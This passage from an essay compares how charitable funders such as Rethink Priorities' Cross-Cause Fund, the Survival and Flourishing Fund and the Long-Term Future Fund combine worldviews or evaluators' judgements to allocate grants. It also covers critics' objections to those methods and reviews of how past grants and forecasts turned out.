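| Average of the three allocations | $93 million | $23 million | $83 million |

If the donor averages allocations and gives 10% credence to maximising expected value across worldviews, that method can direct at most $20 million, however many people might live in the future. Averaging values instead would lead to the result that Beckstead and Thomas warn about, where a little credence in fanaticism determines the whole decision. Rethink Priorities has to choose between the two approaches before it runs the model.

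Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, especially for someone who gives a little credence to many theories. Small changes to the list of projects can also radically change the results. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation prefers bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from controlling the budget.

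### The split and its critics

Commenters on the announcement put animal welfare's share of the fund at 46%, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities attributes the large share to the number of animals that can plausibly suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. Global health funds still receive some of the money because they can spend more of it effectively before their results decline. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the division among AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons than in the rest of the split.

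Chris Leong doubted that animal welfare should get so much funding when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already reduced the value of all work outside AI by 40%. He had reached that figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. Raising the discount to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI safety. It would reduce total funding for catastrophic risks, because the same discount applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

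Nick Laing worried that the research team was biased, because he thought half of its members had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that Laing had listed the wrong people, that the project's leader began her career in global health research, and that supporters of all three causes had complained to him about bias against them. He asked critics to identify the specific inputs they thought were wrong. Laing argued that a model like this may involve hundreds of subjective decisions, and that publishing them doesn't guarantee balance. I think he is right, because readers can easily check one assumption but will find it much harder to notice that many small ones are slightly biased in the same direction.

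Vasco Grilo challenged one of the model's inputs. The Donor Compass is a quiz that lets people run the model with their own views. Its lowest setting, apart from ignoring animals completely, counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's. Shrimps have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, so someone who thinks welfare is proportional to neurons would want a figure a thousand times lower. Davis answered that the quiz was a simplification and that people with detailed opinions should use its advanced mode.

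Grilo also asked about ants and termites in the soil. Hens need different amounts of feed when farmers stop using cages, which changes how much land people farm and therefore how many soil animals there are. He thought the effect on soil animals could be much larger than the benefit to the hens, and had little idea whether it was good or bad. Duffy said the model left out indirect effects like this because nobody yet had a good framework for estimating them across all the funds.

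But the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which Grilo and Laing also considered very uncertain. Duffy defended the difference by saying that researchers already had ways to model extinction risk and broadly agreed that reducing it was good. In those models, she and her colleagues mostly assumed a time of perils, which she called a weakness because the risk might instead stay constant or keep returning. Thorstad's calculations show that this assumption matters a great deal, so the common scale leaves out of view a large disagreement about one of its inputs.

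By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had changed several of these features. Its *Methodology* describes six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine, and separate multipliers for AI's effect on each fund instead of one discount. Each worldview can now give less weight to a period because effects may fade, or because nobody can tell whether they are good. It can also give less weight to extreme results, for example by progressively reducing the weight of simulated values in the top 2.5%. Rethink Priorities admits that this threshold is a judgement call and that another would have given different results.

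Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports grants of more than $700,000. In the comments, Duffy explained how she estimated the number of hens that an extra dollar helps through one charity's campaigns against cages. A charity evaluator's best guess was 11, with a range of 2 to 44. Duffy multiplied the charity's own figure of two by 6 to 15, to allow for changes that the campaigns had brought forward, then cut the result by 70% because new spending is probably less effective than past spending. She gave the two sources equal weight and estimated 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

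Duffy called the 70% a rough guess and noted that the two sources might not be independent, which would make the range too narrow. While checking the calculation for Grilo, she found that the published range had wrongly ended at 22, and corrected it. Because the model was explicit, an outsider could question a number and get it corrected. But the model needed a lot of guesswork even for hens, whose cages people can count.

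### One enthusiast or the average

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, combines people's judgements instead of worldviews. Its largest backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who debated the Singularity Institute with Karnofsky in 2011. Several recommenders read the applications. For each organisation, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be once the organisation has received a given amount. They then discuss and revise their curves. The funders draw similar curves to show how far they want to defer to each recommender. A program then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the funders can adjust the result before deciding on the grants.

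A simplified case shows how this differs from averaging. Two recommenders each control $500,000 and value a dollar to three organisations as follows:

| Organisation | First recommender | Second recommender | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | $300,000 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | None |
| Z | 0 | 6 | 3 | $200,000 |

The first recommender gives $300,000 to X and the remaining $200,000 to Y. The second gives $200,000 to Z and $300,000 to Y. If they had pooled their money and followed the average values, X would still have received $300,000, but Y would have received the other $700,000 and Z nothing. Z gets money only because one recommender is enthusiastic about it. The fund has said it designed the system to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes.

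In this simplified version, a recommender can't gain influence by using bigger numbers. If the first recommender multiplied every value by a million, the grants would stay the same, because that person would still control only $500,000. Large numbers affect only the judgement of the recommender who uses them, as with worldviews in a bargain.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for work on existential risk, has used an average instead. One fund manager investigates an application, and the managers then score it from −5 to +5. The fund has generally made the grant if the average was above about 2.5. If four managers give scores of 5, 5, 1 and −3, the average is 2 and the applicant gets nothing, although two managers gave the highest possible score. The scale also caps scores, so a project that someone thinks could save 10^16 lives can't score more than 5.

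Funding a project when any one evaluator supports it catches more outstanding projects, but requiring a majority keeps out more harmful ones. Suppose five people judge projects independently, and each has a 30% chance of recognising an outstanding one. An outstanding project then has an 83% chance of being funded if one supporter is enough, but only a 16% chance if it needs a majority. If each person also has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an outstanding one, a harmful project has a 41% chance of being funded under the first rule and less than a 1% chance under the second.

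Relying on one enthusiast therefore suits projects that will at worst waste the money. Where a project could make a catastrophe more likely, as some research on dangerous pathogens could, the funder has more reason to weigh the other evaluators' objections. People can raise such objections during the Survival and Flourishing Fund's discussions and final adjustments, or by giving a score of −3 at the Long-Term Future Fund.

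### Checking past grants

These funders' records can show whether people can use a procedure and learn from it, but not which procedure saves more lives, because none of the funders can find out how much extinction risk its grants removed. A few reviews have tested parts of the reasoning that are easier to check.

In 2021, the researcher Nuño Sempere published a review of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. He had too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

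That is a fairly good success rate, perhaps too good for a fund that backs long shots. But Sempere compared each grant with what people had expected of it, so a small research project could succeed by producing a small piece of research. A hits-based funder would care more about whether any of the 23 grants was outstanding, which a count of successes doesn't show.

Open Philanthropy has tested its staff's forecasts. Staff investigating a grant often write down predictions, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. Javier Prieto analysed 743 of these in *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) and found an average Brier score of 0.217. That is better, but not by much, than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The score partly reflects how hard the questions were, since nobody can do much better than 0.25 on events that really are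 close to even.

Prieto warned that the 743 predictions weren't a random sample and that the people who made them had usually also scored them. The predictions also covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes. A larger problem for work on extinction is that a project can reach every milestone without making anyone safer. Forecasts like these test whether staff understand the people they fund, but they don't test the estimate of risk reduction, which varied most in the earlier calculations.

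Funders have also sometimes criticised their own overall spending. In a review of Open Philanthropy's work in 2024, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical AI safety. He had new information about how quickly AI was advancing and how much safety work the field could absorb, but no measurement of the risk that faster spending would have removed.
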